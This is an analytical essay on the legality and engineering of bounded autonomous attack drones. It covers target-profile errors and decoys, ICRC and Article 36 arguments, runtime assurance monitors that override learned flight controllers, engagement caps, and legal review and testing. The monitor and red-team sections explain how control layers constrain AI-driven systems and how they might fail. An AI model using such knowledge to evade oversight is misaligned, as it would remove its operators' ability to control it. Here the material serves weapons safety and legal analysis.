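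The ICRC says users must understand whether darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect a weapon's sensors and algorithms. Sales material rarely helps much. For example, the Mini Harpy's maker, IAI, lists "mission execution even under adverse weather conditions" among its features, but users can't learn from that claim how often the weapon makes errors in snow or fog.

Independent evidence is also limited. Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from brochures, official statements, media reports and other open sources. They had not used the weapons or observed tests, and they could not tell whether armed forces had fielded every autonomous feature. Reports on Russia's V2U loitering munition do not establish how often it chooses the right target. A planner therefore needs error rates from tests in conditions like those of the mission. Without them, relying on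 a manufacturer's percentage would be reckless.

Decoys can defeat even a profile that rarely matches anything civilian. An enemy might copy a radar's shape or place a cheap transmitter in a field. Suppose the quiet area also contains eight decoys that match the profile as often as real radars do. On average, the classifier would flag 3.6 radars, 7.2 decoys and 0.4 civilian vehicles, so only 32% of detections would be radars. With four attacks allowed, the patrol would destroy 1.3 radars on average.

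Decoys in empty fields mostly waste missiles. Decoys near houses are worse, because an attack on one can kill people without destroying anything of military value. A commander who responds to decoys by raising the cap also allows more attacks on civilian vehicles. It is better to add another sensor, or to change the profile between missions and test it again before use.

A drone that updated its own target profile during the mission would not be staying within a set limit. Speakers at the ICRC's 2016 meeting discussed research on software that could learn new targets in real time and add them to its library. Article 36 objects that the commander's legal judgement would then no longer apply to the conditions under which the weapon attacked. In the patrol, a drone that learned to recognize a new radar might report it when it returned, but it should not attack that type of radar until people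 had approved the type as a target.

### Targets whose status can change

Even a perfect classifier cannot determine whether a target is lawful if its sensors cannot detect the difference. Suppose the patrol's permitted class were lorries carrying ammunition. The enemy has ten in the box, and 100 of the 400 civilian vehicles are lorries of the same model. Software that recognized this model without error would flag all 110 lorries, of which only 9% would be carrying ammunition.

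The ICRC's examples of civilian objects that can become military objectives include a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A target profile can describe the hotel's shape but not who is currently staying there. The bridge is even harder to profile because its status depends on what the enemy intends to do.

| Target class | What a profile can establish fairly well | What it leaves open |
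|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | The type of equipment, which is military by nature | Which side owns it and who is nearby |
| Military submarine | Its type, from sound and shape | Which side owns it, if both use the same type |
| Utility truck used by soldiers | The model of truck | Whether soldiers or fleeing civilians are inside |
| Person carrying a rifle | Body shape, heat and perhaps the weapon | Whether the person is a fighter, and whether he or she is surrendering or wounded |

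The submarine and truck examples come from the ICRC, which thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a submarine profile but sees a high risk that fleeing civilians' trucks would trigger a truck profile. This supports the ICRC's proposal to permit only targets that are military by nature. The patrol's permitted class should therefore be "air-defence radar" rather than "vehicle belonging to an air-defence battery", which could include a rented lorry that delivers the crew's food.

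Some people suggest adding profiles of things the drone must not attack, such as ambulances. A drone might hold fire whenever it recognized a red cross or red crescent. Article 36 worries that this would reverse the legal presumption that things are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, since civilians would have to make themselves recognizable to a machine. Enemy soldiers might also misuse the emblem once they learned it stopped attacks.

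These are good reasons not to rely on such a feature, but it can still be an extra safeguard, because a rule that can only stop attacks cannot by itself cause a wrongful one. The commander should judge the mission as if the feature did not exist. An ambulance covered in mud may not match the profile, and most civilian vehicles have no emblem.

### Whether people can be a target class

One argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on target profiles of people is that a person's legal status depends on behavior and intentions that sensors cannot reliably interpret. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whether the thief wanted to help the enemy or only to sell the weapons. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft only in the first case, because it counts as direct participation in the fighting.

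Surrender and injury are also hard to recognise. A soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands may make much the same movements as one preparing to fire. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A wounded soldier might lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently. The ICRC also warns that using many autonomous weapons at once could leave no survivors, which may break the rule against denying quarter, meaning refusing to spare people who can no longer fight.

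Article 36 makes a different argument, based on dignity. It holds that a machine that kills people for matching a sensor pattern reduces them to data, even if they are all enemy soldiers. The group also fears that machine-learned profiles could select people by race, age or sex. It considers this danger plausible, given suggestions that US assessments of drone strikes had assumed military-age men to be combatants.

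Defenders of such weapons can reply that a machine can wait before attacking. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting discussed the 2004 battle of Fallujah, in which US Marines had to tell civilians from combatants in a split second. A machine might wait longer for signs of who someone was. This is a strong reply because hesitating may get a soldier killed, whereas it may mean only the loss of a drone. But waiting helps only if the drone can recognize surrender when it happens.

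Another reply is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. Article 36 accepts that existing law might permit this if civilians were effectively kept out of the area for as long as the weapon was active. However, the area could still contain wounded soldiers, and a geofence set in advance cannot exclude soldiers who surrender later.

Supporters could also point out that soldiers sometimes kill people who are trying to surrender. If a machine made this mistake less often, a prohibition could lead to more deaths. The comparison is fair in principle, but a realistic test of surrender under fire would be very hard to stage. Good enough evidence of accuracy might persuade people who object only on legal grounds, but it would not answer the argument from dignity, which applies even if the machine makes no mistakes.

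A prohibition on targeting people would still leave a radar's crew at risk, and the drone would probably not notice if they were trying to surrender beside the radar. Article 36 answers that using people as the target profile differs from harming people while attacking an object. That difference is real, but it does not make the crew safer. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that such a prohibition would not resolve all the concerns about autonomous weapons.

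When drones are out of contact, the arguments for excluding people as targets seem stronger than the arguments against, because no operator can see a surrender and stop the attack. But commanders would lose a useful option. To stop infantry crossing a river at night with drones, for example, they would need a working link so that a person could choose the targets.

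## Making the drone obey the limits on board

Nobody can prove that the software flying the patrol's drones will always keep them within their limits, especially if part of it is a neural network trained to fly. Engineers can work around this with runtime assurance, in which a second, much simpler program monitors the first and overrides it when the drone is about to break a limit. The method suits geofences and altitude limits best. With some changes it also works for time limits and engagement caps, but it does little to enforce the permitted target class.

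### How the override works

A system of this kind rescued a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The student passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The system automatically rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

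On the patrol, the sequence at the edge of the geofence would be similar:

1. The main controller decides what it wants the drone to do, such as bank right to follow a radar signal.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position, speed and heading, and works out whether the drone could still turn back in time.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a switch disconnects the main controller and connects a backup controller, which flies one simple maneuver, such as a level turn away from the edge.
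5. When the drone is well inside again, the monitor can return control to the main controller.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 design called Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

The standards organization ASTM first published F3269, a standard for civil drones, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, requires the parts in the list above and adds an *input manager*, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses it. For example, it might reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, or compare several sensors and discard a reading that disagrees with the rest.

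The standard has two lines, much like the patrol's turning line and the edge of its box. The backup takes over when the drone reaches the inner line, called the *trigger threshold*. The outer line is the bound itself, and if the drone crosses it, the runtime assurance system has failed. A backup that keeps the drone between the two lines still succeeds, even if it never returns the drone to normal flight.

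Designers also have to work out the system's *coverage*, meaning the situations in which a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. The patrol's backup turn might work only above 30 metres per second, because a slower drone would stall in the bank. A drone approaching the edge at 28 metres per second would then be outside the coverage, even though the monitor could detect the edge. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within its coverage, so the patrol would need a minimum speed as well as a geofence.

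### Why the monitor is easier to check

To check a learned pilot directly, engineers would have to consider everything it might do in every kind of weather and in response to every signal. The monitor only has to determine whether the drone can still turn back, not how to search for radars.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to recheck the monitor each time somebody updates the main controller. This suits armed forces that want to change their software every few weeks, although a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms may still need a new review under the Pentagon's directive.

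The monitor has to be much better than the software it supervises, or at least much better tested. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, it needs the same level of assurance that regulators would otherwise have demanded of the main controller. Engineers still have to do this rigorous work, but they can do it on a few pages of code instead of a neural network.

The drone still needs a good main controller. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design. If the main controller kept flying at the fence, runtime assurance might keep the drone within its bounds, but the drone would spend its hour on patrol turning round instead of looking for radars.

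### The mathematics of staying inside

The monitor needs a measure of how much room the drone has left, which engineers call a *safety function*, written *h*. For a geofence, *h* can be the signed distance to the edge. For any bound, *h* is negative only when the drone is outside it.

Several bounds can share one function if *h* is the smallest of their values. A drone that is 1,200 m from the nearest side of the box, 300 m above its floor and 40 m below its ceiling has an *h* of 40. If it climbs through the ceiling, *h* turns negative, however far away the sides are. Choosing the units takes some care, because a drone in level flight 40 m below a ceiling has plenty of room, while a drone flying straight at a fence 40 m away has almost none.

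A drone can be unsafe even when *h* is positive. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling 100 miles per hour. The car is still within its limits because it has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Engineers want a set of states that the drone can never leave once inside, called a *forward invariant* set. A state includes speed and heading as well as position, so two drones at the same point can be in different states, one safe and one unsafe.

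This guarantee applies only to a drone that starts inside the set. The patrol's base is 60 km from the box, so a drone told to stay in the box would be breaking its geofence on the runway. The planner can add a flight corridor from the base to the permitted area, or have the fence switch on when the drone arrives. The corridor is the better choice because the fence might fail to switch on.

Finding the invariant set directly is very hard for an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a shortcut. Their software repeatedly simulates the backup maneuver from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest value of *h* along the way. It also checks that the maneuver ends in a *backup set*, a small group of states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. In symbols:

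*h_I*(*x*) = min { *h_b*(state after *T* seconds of backup), smallest *h* during those *T* seconds }

Here *x* is the current state, *T* is the length of the simulation, and *h_b* is zero or more inside the backup set. If *h_I* is zero or more, the backup still works from *x*.

A patrol drone 700 m from the eastern edge and flying straight at it with a tailwind would use the full 524 m margin to turn back, so *h_I* is 176 m. If it is flying parallel to the edge, *h_I* is more than 600 m.

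The backup set also has to suit the shape of the geofence. In the flight tests, the jet's geofence was one straight line, so a half-turn away from it was enough. In the patrol's box, a drone that turned away from the eastern edge and flew straight on would reach the western edge some minutes later. Its backup should therefore end in a circle, with corrections for wind, because a 10 m/s wind would otherwise carry the circle 600 m downwind every minute.

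### Blending the two controllers

A plain switch can make an aircraft lurch at the boundary, and may flip back and forth between the two controllers, a fault called *chattering*. The rule in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* mixes the two sets of commands instead:

command = (1 − *λ*) × main controller + *λ* × backup

*λ* = e^(−*β* × *h_I*)

The weight *λ* is the backup's share of control. It is close to 0 when there is plenty of room and reaches exactly 1 when *h_I* falls to zero (the formula treats a negative *h_I* as zero). The constant *β* sets how sharply *λ* rises as *h_I* falls. With an invented *β* of 0.01 per metre, the shares for a patrol drone would be as follows.

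| Room left (*h_I*) | Backup's share |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.7% |
| 200 m | 14% |
| 70 m | 50% |
| 20 m | 82% |
| 0 m | 100% |

With 70 m of room remaining, if the main controller commanded a roll to the right at 10 degrees per second and the backup commanded a roll to the left at 20, the drone would roll left at 5.

Because the aircraft moves continuously, it must pass through a state where *h_I* is zero before it can leave the safe set. In that state the backup has full control, and it keeps the aircraft inside from every state in the set. This proof does not depend on what the main controller commands, so in theory it holds for a learned pilot, a human or a random number generator. It does assume that the aircraft moves as the model predicts.

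### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tried the system, which they call Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. In September 2024 they completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and every geofence and altitude limit held.

One test set a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 m) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 m). The pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor, but the jet stayed between them. In a geofence test, the jet flew directly at the fence until Guardrails banked it to fly alongside. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into the forbidden area. Later tests combined the geofence with the floor and a limit on *load factor*, the force on the pilot as a multiple of gravity. The last test lasted ten minutes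 and included repeated attempts to break the limits.

The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The permitted range in the first test was 0.2 to 4 g, and Guardrails never commanded anything outside the range it enforced, but the jet overshot the commands because its control system was more complicated than the model. This hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but it shows that an aircraft can exceed its limits even when the software's commands stay within them. The team suggests adding a margin or using a better model.

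Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. On the patrol, early interventions would reduce the search area, in addition to the strip already lost to the turning margin.

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. A sharper takeover would reduce this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. That reason doesn't apply to a drone with nobody on board, so the patrol's designers could give the backup more authority. They would then have to check that this didn't make the drone chatter.

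These are the best available flight results for this method on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft, and the team believes they are the first. But they don't show that the patrol's drones would stay inside their box.

A person flew the VISTA in every test, although the aircraft can also fly under AI control. A pilot deliberately trying to break the rules is a harder test than most software, but a learned controller could find combinations of commands that would never occur to a person and repeat them many times a second. The human pilot could also switch Guardrails off, and did so to end one test, but nobody could switch it off on a drone that was out of contact.

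The model left out wind. For the patrol, a monitor that did not account for a tailwind of 10 metres per second would allow 393 m for turning back instead of the 524 m needed, and so would start the turn about 130 m too late. The model also left out changes in airspeed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests and a slow drone has less speed to lose before it stalls.

Guardrails took the aircraft's position as given, too, so the tests reveal nothing about how it would cope with a false one.

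Fourteen successful tests are also a small sample. A system that fails 19% of such tests would still pass all 14 about one time in twenty. The mathematics and simulations add confidence, but mainly about conditions the model covers.

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test of the method on a much smaller machine, a racing quadcopter. The quadcopter stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing its geofence. The calculations ran on a 10-gram computer, so even a cheap drone could carry a monitor of this kind. However, a person was again flying, and the backup maneuver was to stop and hover, which the patrol's drones cannot do.

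### Time limits and engagement caps

Nagarajan and colleagues list a flight's area and duration among the limits that runtime assurance can enforce. Duration needs different treatment because a drone can't hold off a deadline the way it can turn away from a fence. If *h* were the number of minutes left, it would reach zero whatever the backup did.

For the limit on flying, the solution is to subtract the time the drone needs to get home. The drone can then keep *h* from going negative by heading home when *h* reaches zero. Molnar and colleagues allow for safety functions that change with time like this, for example because another aircraft is moving or someone has updated the geofence, but they tested such functions only in simulation.

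The attack limit is simpler to enforce because the backup is to do nothing. The monitor can sit between the main controller and the weapon. When the main controller sends a command to fire, the monitor checks that the aim point is inside the engagement area and that the missile would land before the time limit. If either check fails, the firing circuit stays open and the weapon cannot fire. Blending would make no sense here because a missile is either fired or not.

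The same gate can enforce an engagement cap. The monitor keeps a count of the attacks left and refuses every request once the count reaches zero. It should lower the count before the missile leaves. If the power fails between the two steps, the drone loses a permitted attack, but with the opposite order it could make one too many. Like the countdown, the count has to survive a restart.

A limit on the number of attacks requires a definition of an attack. Two missiles fired at one radar could count as one attack or two, and a missile that fails to leave its rail might not count at all. Counting every firing command is the easiest rule to check, and if it miscounts, the drone makes fewer attacks than allowed.

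The closest published work to an engagement cap is *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Before a car carries out each high-level command, the framework checks whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could stop a patrol drone from setting off for the far corner of the box without enough fuel to return, but it would not determine whether an attack was a good use of the cap.

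### Why a target class does not fit

Runtime assurance depends on the monitor having better information than the software it supervises, or at least reliable information. The monitor can have its own satellite receiver to check position, but to check target class it usually has only the main classifier's match score.

ASTM forbids the monitor to use such unassured data directly. The data must first pass through the input manager, which could check that a match score lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change sharply between frames. But a classifier that consistently misidentified a crane with a high match score would pass both checks.

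The score is also a poor safety function, because there is no backup maneuver that makes an object more of a radar.

A monitor can still enforce part of the target profile if that part is a simple measurement. The patrol's monitor could have its own radio receiver and block firing unless it detected a signal in the frequency band of the permitted radars. This would prevent an attack on an ordinary crane, however the classifier labelled it, but the check would have the same weaknesses as any signal profile. Designers should probably include such a check wherever they can and treat the rest of the classification as unprotected.

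### One cap for four drones

If the patrol's four drones share a cap of two attacks and each keeps its own copy of the count, jamming could let them make eight attacks in total.

Taking turns doesn't solve this. If one drone has permission for the first ten minutes and another for the next ten, the second still cannot determine whether the first has fired. Treating silence as a sign that no drone has fired is worse, because a jammed drone is silent even if it has fired.

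Permitting only two drones to attack, once each, remains the reliable method, because it needs no messages. Giving each of the two its own half of the box also prevents them from both attacking the same radar.

This means the patrol misses some chances to attack. If the four radars are in random places, a given quarter of the box contains at least one of them 68% of the time. If each drone searches its own quarter and never misses a radar, the two armed drones would therefore use 1.4 of their two attacks on average. With a perfect link, the patrol would always use both. The armed drones could search the whole box alone, but one pass would take about 42 minutes instead of 21. The unarmed drones would be of little use during the mission unless they could tell the armed ones what they had found.

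Drones that come close together may be able to exchange short messages despite the jamming. One could then transfer its permission to attack to another, as long as it deletes its own copy before sending the message. If the message gets lost, the patrol has one attack fewer. If the sender instead keeps its copy until the other drone confirms, a lost confirmation leaves both with permission to attack. Further confirmations don't help, because the last one can always get lost. Each permission also needs its own serial number, so that a drone that receives the same message twice doesn't count two attacks.

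If a drone crashes, the permission it carries is lost. Another drone should not inherit that permission after a long silence, because the missing drone might still be flying normally behind a hill. Commanders who dislike losing attacks this way can argue for a higher cap before launch.

### Who can change a limit, and how to protect it

The main controller should not be able to write to the memory that holds the bounds. ASTM accepts bounds that move during a flight, such as the patrol's shrinking fence, but designers have to determine them beforehand.

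People may need to change a bound when the link returns briefly. Any authorized operator should be able to shrink the area or bring the time limit forward, since a mistake will usually just mean the patrol misses some targets. Extending either should require approval from the commander who made the original judgement, and perhaps from a second person, and should never go beyond what senior officials approved for the weapon.

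Even a tighter limit can arrive too late for the drone to obey it. If an operator draws a new keep-out zone 200 m in front of a drone, the drone cannot avoid entering it. It can still hold fire at once and leave by the shortest safe route, but the software needs a rule for this before launch. The drone should also ignore an incomplete update, because half of a new polygon joined to half of the old one could enclose an area the operator never intended.

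An enemy may also try to change the limits. Afman and colleagues warned in 2018 that attackers could take over a drone's radio link, tamper with software updates or infect the ordinary computers that many ground stations run on. A digital signature lets the drone reject orders from anyone who lacks the secret key. But an attacker could still record a genuine order, such as one extending the time limit by 20 minutes, and send it again later, so each order also needs a number that the drone will accept only once. An infected ground station may sign false orders with a valid key, so it is safer to keep the key for loosening limits on a separate device.

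Accidental damage to the stored limits is easier to deal with. The monitor can store a checksum, a short number computed from the limits, and recompute it regularly during the flight. If the new checksum differs from the stored one, the drone should hold fire and return home.

Limits can also be out of date even when they are intact. Afman and colleagues searched online discussions of runaway hobby drones and found that the most common cause was the "return to home" setting. Impatient owners took off before the drone had saved its new starting point, so it flew towards the previous one, sometimes several states away. A military crew could make the same mistake by launching with yesterday's engagement area. Labelling each set of limits with a mission number and date, and blocking the drone from arming unless both match its orders, would catch this mistake.

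### When two limits conflict

A drone can satisfy every limit on attacking by holding fire, so those limits never conflict with each other, but limits on flying can. If a patrol drone is low on fuel and its only route home crosses a keep-out zone over a town, it must either carry a live warhead over the town or come down somewhere else.

If several monitors recommend different actions, ASTM requires an *arbitrator* to choose among them, so that exactly one controller is flying the aircraft at any moment. The standard doesn't supply an order of priority, so the designer has to set one, for instance by preferring the backup with the least risky outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem.

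For the patrol, bringing the drone down on empty ground chosen in advance is probably better than flying it across the town. A commander might decide otherwise if the enemy would capture it there.

Many conflicts are avoidable. If the monitor had included the detour round the town when it calculated the time needed to get home, the drone would have left earlier. A well-chosen backup also helps. On the VISTA, the backup was a turn at constant height, which moved the jet away from the geofence without taking it through the floor or the ceiling.

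### The helicopter that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy drone failed to follow its instructions for a lost link and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. The drone, an MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter, was on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter should then have returned to base, but it headed northwest instead.

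The drone travelled 23 miles (37 km) off course. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying that it was about 40 miles from Washington and that controllers brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact. They restored the link by switching to another ground control station. The patrol could not count on this switch restoring its link under jamming.

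According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which relied partly on the trade magazine Aviation Week, a command apparently reached the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The command cancelled the routine, and the helicopter kept flying. An admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". The Navy changed the software and its operating procedures, and FlightGlobal later reported that the Fire Scout had flown again on 10 October.

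The fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, because the fault appeared only when a command arrived at a particular moment. That would happen more often on the patrol, where jamming may cut and restore the link dozens of times an hour. Testers should therefore send commands, including incomplete ones, at many moments around the loss of the link. The drone could also stay in its lost-link routine until an operator deliberately ends it, instead of leaving it when any command arrives.

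As a backup, a separate geofence monitor would have checked the helicopter's position and turned it back at the edge of its test area, regardless of whether the link was working or which routine was running. The monitor should not share code with the lost-link routine, or the same flaw could disable both.

The last resort may be to shoot the drone down from another aircraft. The Register also describes an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that stopped responding and failed to follow its safety routine. A crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

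## Judging whether the bounded drone is predictable enough to release

The patrol as first planned is not predictable enough to release, even if every drone obeys every limit, because it covers 200 square kilometres with 400 civilian vehicles and may last an hour out of contact. A smaller version might be predictable enough if the planner cuts the engagement area to 40 square kilometres containing 40 civilian vehicles, ends permission to attack 20 minutes after the last valid command, and arms only two of the four drones, with one attack each. Before attacking, a drone would also have to detect a radar's signal as well as recognize its shape. Tests can show how well the drones keep to these limits, but somebody still has to judge whether the limits are narrow enough for that place on that day.

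### Why fewer possible outcomes should help

Dividing the original box into one-kilometre squares and the hour into minutes gives 12,000 combinations of place and time in which a strike could happen. The smaller patrol covers 40 squares and has 800 combinations. Testers can simulate a strike in each of the 800 many times, with different winds and traffic. A legal reviewer can then approve the weapon for conditions like those tested. Before launch, the commander can look at the 40 squares on a map and consider whether a strike in each would be lawful.

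This is the best argument for hard limits, and it is essentially the ICRC's reason for wanting them.

But counting squares and minutes makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the same square at the same minute may be an empty field one day and hold a funeral procession the next. Limits restrict the drone, but the outcome also depends on what everyone else in the area is doing. On the original patrol, one drone might destroy a radar in a wood, another might destroy a radar beside a bus queue, and a third might attack a crane, all without breaking a limit on area, time or number of attacks.

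Civilians can also enter a small area that was empty when the planner drew it. If one group enters each square kilometre every hour on average, about 13 groups will enter the smaller area in 20 minutes, compared with 200 in the original box in an hour. Even so, if the groups stop at random places and stay there, a strike at the end of the 20 minutes has only about a 1% chance of catching a new group inside the warhead's danger circle. The chance is higher if people gather where radars park.

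### Whether a known error rate is enough

Supporters of bounded drones can point out that commanders already use weapons whose effects they can predict only on average. An artillery officer knows roughly how widely shells scatter but not where each one will land.

The comparison with shells works well for a geofence, where the errors come from wind, navigation and reaction time, but less well for target recognition. Shells of one type scatter in much the same way from day to day, whereas a classifier's mistakes may cluster on one kind of object that nobody tested, like the beet harvesters. In that case, an average error rate measured in spring is almost no help in predicting errors in October.

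The ICRC takes a stricter view. It equates using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain with "blind firing". It is also sceptical of complex swarms, because the drones' interactions can produce behaviour that nobody designed. People can only estimate how likely each behaviour is under the conditions they expect, and the ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. The patrol partly avoids this problem because its two armed drones do not need to exchange messages or share a count of attacks.

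The ICRC's position is much more persuasive about errors that nobody has measured in conditions like those of the attack than about known error rates. If it made every weapon with a known error rate unlawful, it would rule out artillery too. A commander who knows that the classifier flags fewer than 1% of vehicles in the district and weather of the attack can use that figure to judge whether the drone is predictable enough to release.

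### The legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each member state to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the duty is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews under its own rules.

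The reviewer judges the drone in its normal or expected use, without a particular mission in mind. For the patrol's drone, the evidence should include:

- the target profile, and the civilian objects most likely to match it
- error rates from tests, broken down by season, weather and type of surroundings
- what the drone does under jamming, false satellite signals and decoys
- how the monitor enforces each limit, and what happens when the monitor fails
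- the warhead's effects.

Limits help the reviewer because they define normal use. Approval for open country with no more than one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, without snow, and for up to 20 minutes after the last valid command gives a commander conditions to check, while approval "for use against air-defence radars" would give little guidance. Buchan argues that the review should also inform commanders about how they can use a complex weapon lawfully. That seems right for a bounded drone, because the engineers and lawyers who know where it fails will probably not be there when it takes off.

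Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) calls reviews essential but insufficient, partly because methods developed for traditional weapons do not transfer easily to military AI.

A weapon can also pass review and then do harm because of how people use it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* gives the example of Lavender and Gospel, software that Israel's armed forces have used for targeting in Gaza. Both could in principle meet the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, because the problem lies less in their design than in how people use them. Both support human decisions, so neither is an autonomous weapon, but the patrol's drone could fail in the same way if a reviewer approved it for open country and people then used it over a market town.

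### The decision about one mission

The commander, usually with a legal adviser, has to decide whether to launch these drones at this place today. Most of the evidence is hours or minutes old: surveillance pictures, the weather, the position of friendly troops and reports of decoys. The adviser compares this evidence with the conditions in the legal review. If the reviewer assumed one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and the latest pictures show three, the approval does not cover the mission.

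The commander also has to consider other weapons. The ICRC argues that if another feasible weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the rules on precautions may require the commander to choose it. A crewed aircraft might qualify, but sending one within range of four working air-defence radars could get the pilot killed, and military considerations like this affect what counts as feasible. If a relay aircraft could keep the radio link open, the commander would find it much harder to justify sending the drones out of contact.

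In the ICRC's view, equipping a drone to deactivate itself is not enough to satisfy the duty of precaution. The commander who relies on the patrol's 20-minute limit must still look for civilians before launch.

Military advantage also depends on the mission. If the patrol is part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh each radar's destruction in light of what the whole attack should achieve. If the patrol is only hunting for radars, the commander has to weigh each strike separately. The same civilian risk could therefore be proportionate in one mission and excessive in another, even if the drone and its limits stay the same.

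### When an update calls for a new review

Enemies will try to fool the drones, so the software will need frequent updates. The *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognized them. The participants wanted an update. Such updates may have to reach the field within hours, which would rarely leave time for a full legal review.

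According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. That includes any change to how the weapon selects or attacks targets, such as one made through machine learning. The Department of Defense requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A change in how the drone passes from one state to another, such as from searching to returning home, may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington had a fault in this kind of transition.

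Before a weapon enters service, the department also wants proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming speed is a safety requirement because a drone known to mistake cranes for radars should not go uncorrected for months.

For the patrol, a sensible division of updates might look like this.

| Change | Tests to repeat | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
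| New colours on the operator's map | Display checks | No |
| A sharper turn at the fence | Geofence flights in different winds | Probably not, if the fence itself stays the same |
| A classifier retrained on the same radars | Error rates on radars and on civilian vehicles | Yes, unless the reviewer approved such updates in advance |
| A new type of radar | All target tests | Yes, and perhaps new approval from senior officials |

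Advance approval could make it realistic to update the classifier within hours. The reviewer would set maximum error rates and choose test images beforehand, and the approval would cover any retrained version that passed. But the old test images would not contain whatever new thing prompted the update. After the tyre trick, engineers might train the classifier to label a large vehicle covered in tyres as a tank, which would put every lorry delivering tyres at risk. Testers would need to add pictures of such lorries before anyone used the update.

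Cyber weapons, like learning systems, change after approval. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests using experience with legal reviews of cyber weapons as a guide to when a learning system needs another review.

### From simulation to flights without a link

Testers should begin with simulation, because it costs little and nobody gets hurt. They can run the patrol thousands of times, moving the radars and civilian vehicles, changing the wind, and cutting the radio link or satellite navigation at random moments. If a simulated drone breaks a limit, engineers can look for the fault. A clean record is weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulation may leave out something that causes trouble in flight. Testers should compare some simulated flights with real ones before trusting the rest.

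In the hardware tests that come next, the real flight computer sits on a bench, receives simulated sensor readings and controls a firing circuit connected to a lamp. Testers can restart the computer halfway through the countdown, set its clock back an hour, or cut the power just after it lowers the count of remaining attacks. If the lamp lights when it should not, the weapon gate has failed.

Testers then fly the drone over an empty range with inert missiles. They cut the link at many points, including during a turn and just before an attack. They should also restore it for a second or two and cut it again, as jamming might. Range operators will normally require a separate radio for ending the flight in an emergency. The drone's mission software must not be able to detect that radio, or the testers will be measuring a drone that is still partly in contact.

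Another team should then try to make the drone break its rules, because testers who only follow the planned mission are unlikely to find much unanticipated behavior. The team could drive a radar across the edge of the engagement area to lure the drone after it, replay yesterday's orders, or park a crane beside a radio transmitter. The team could also replace the main controller with a program written to attack the fence, as the human pilot did on the VISTA. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against possible enemy actions and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior.

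The patrol's testers should repeat the turns after a missile leaves the aircraft, because the drone is then lighter and may balance differently. A weight and balance error destroyed an American prototype in April 2026.

### Both sides of each limit

Most faults in a limit should show up close to it, so testers need cases just inside and just outside it. The cases inside matter because a drone that refused every attack would pass all the tests outside its limits.

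| Limit | The drone should attack | The drone must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement area | Target 190 m inside the edge | Target 110 m inside the edge |
| Time | Firing request 12 seconds before expiry | Firing request 8 seconds before expiry |
| Target class | A permitted radar, partly hidden | The most similar radar that is not permitted, and a crane beside a transmitter |
| Engagement cap of one | First request | Second request, including after a restart |

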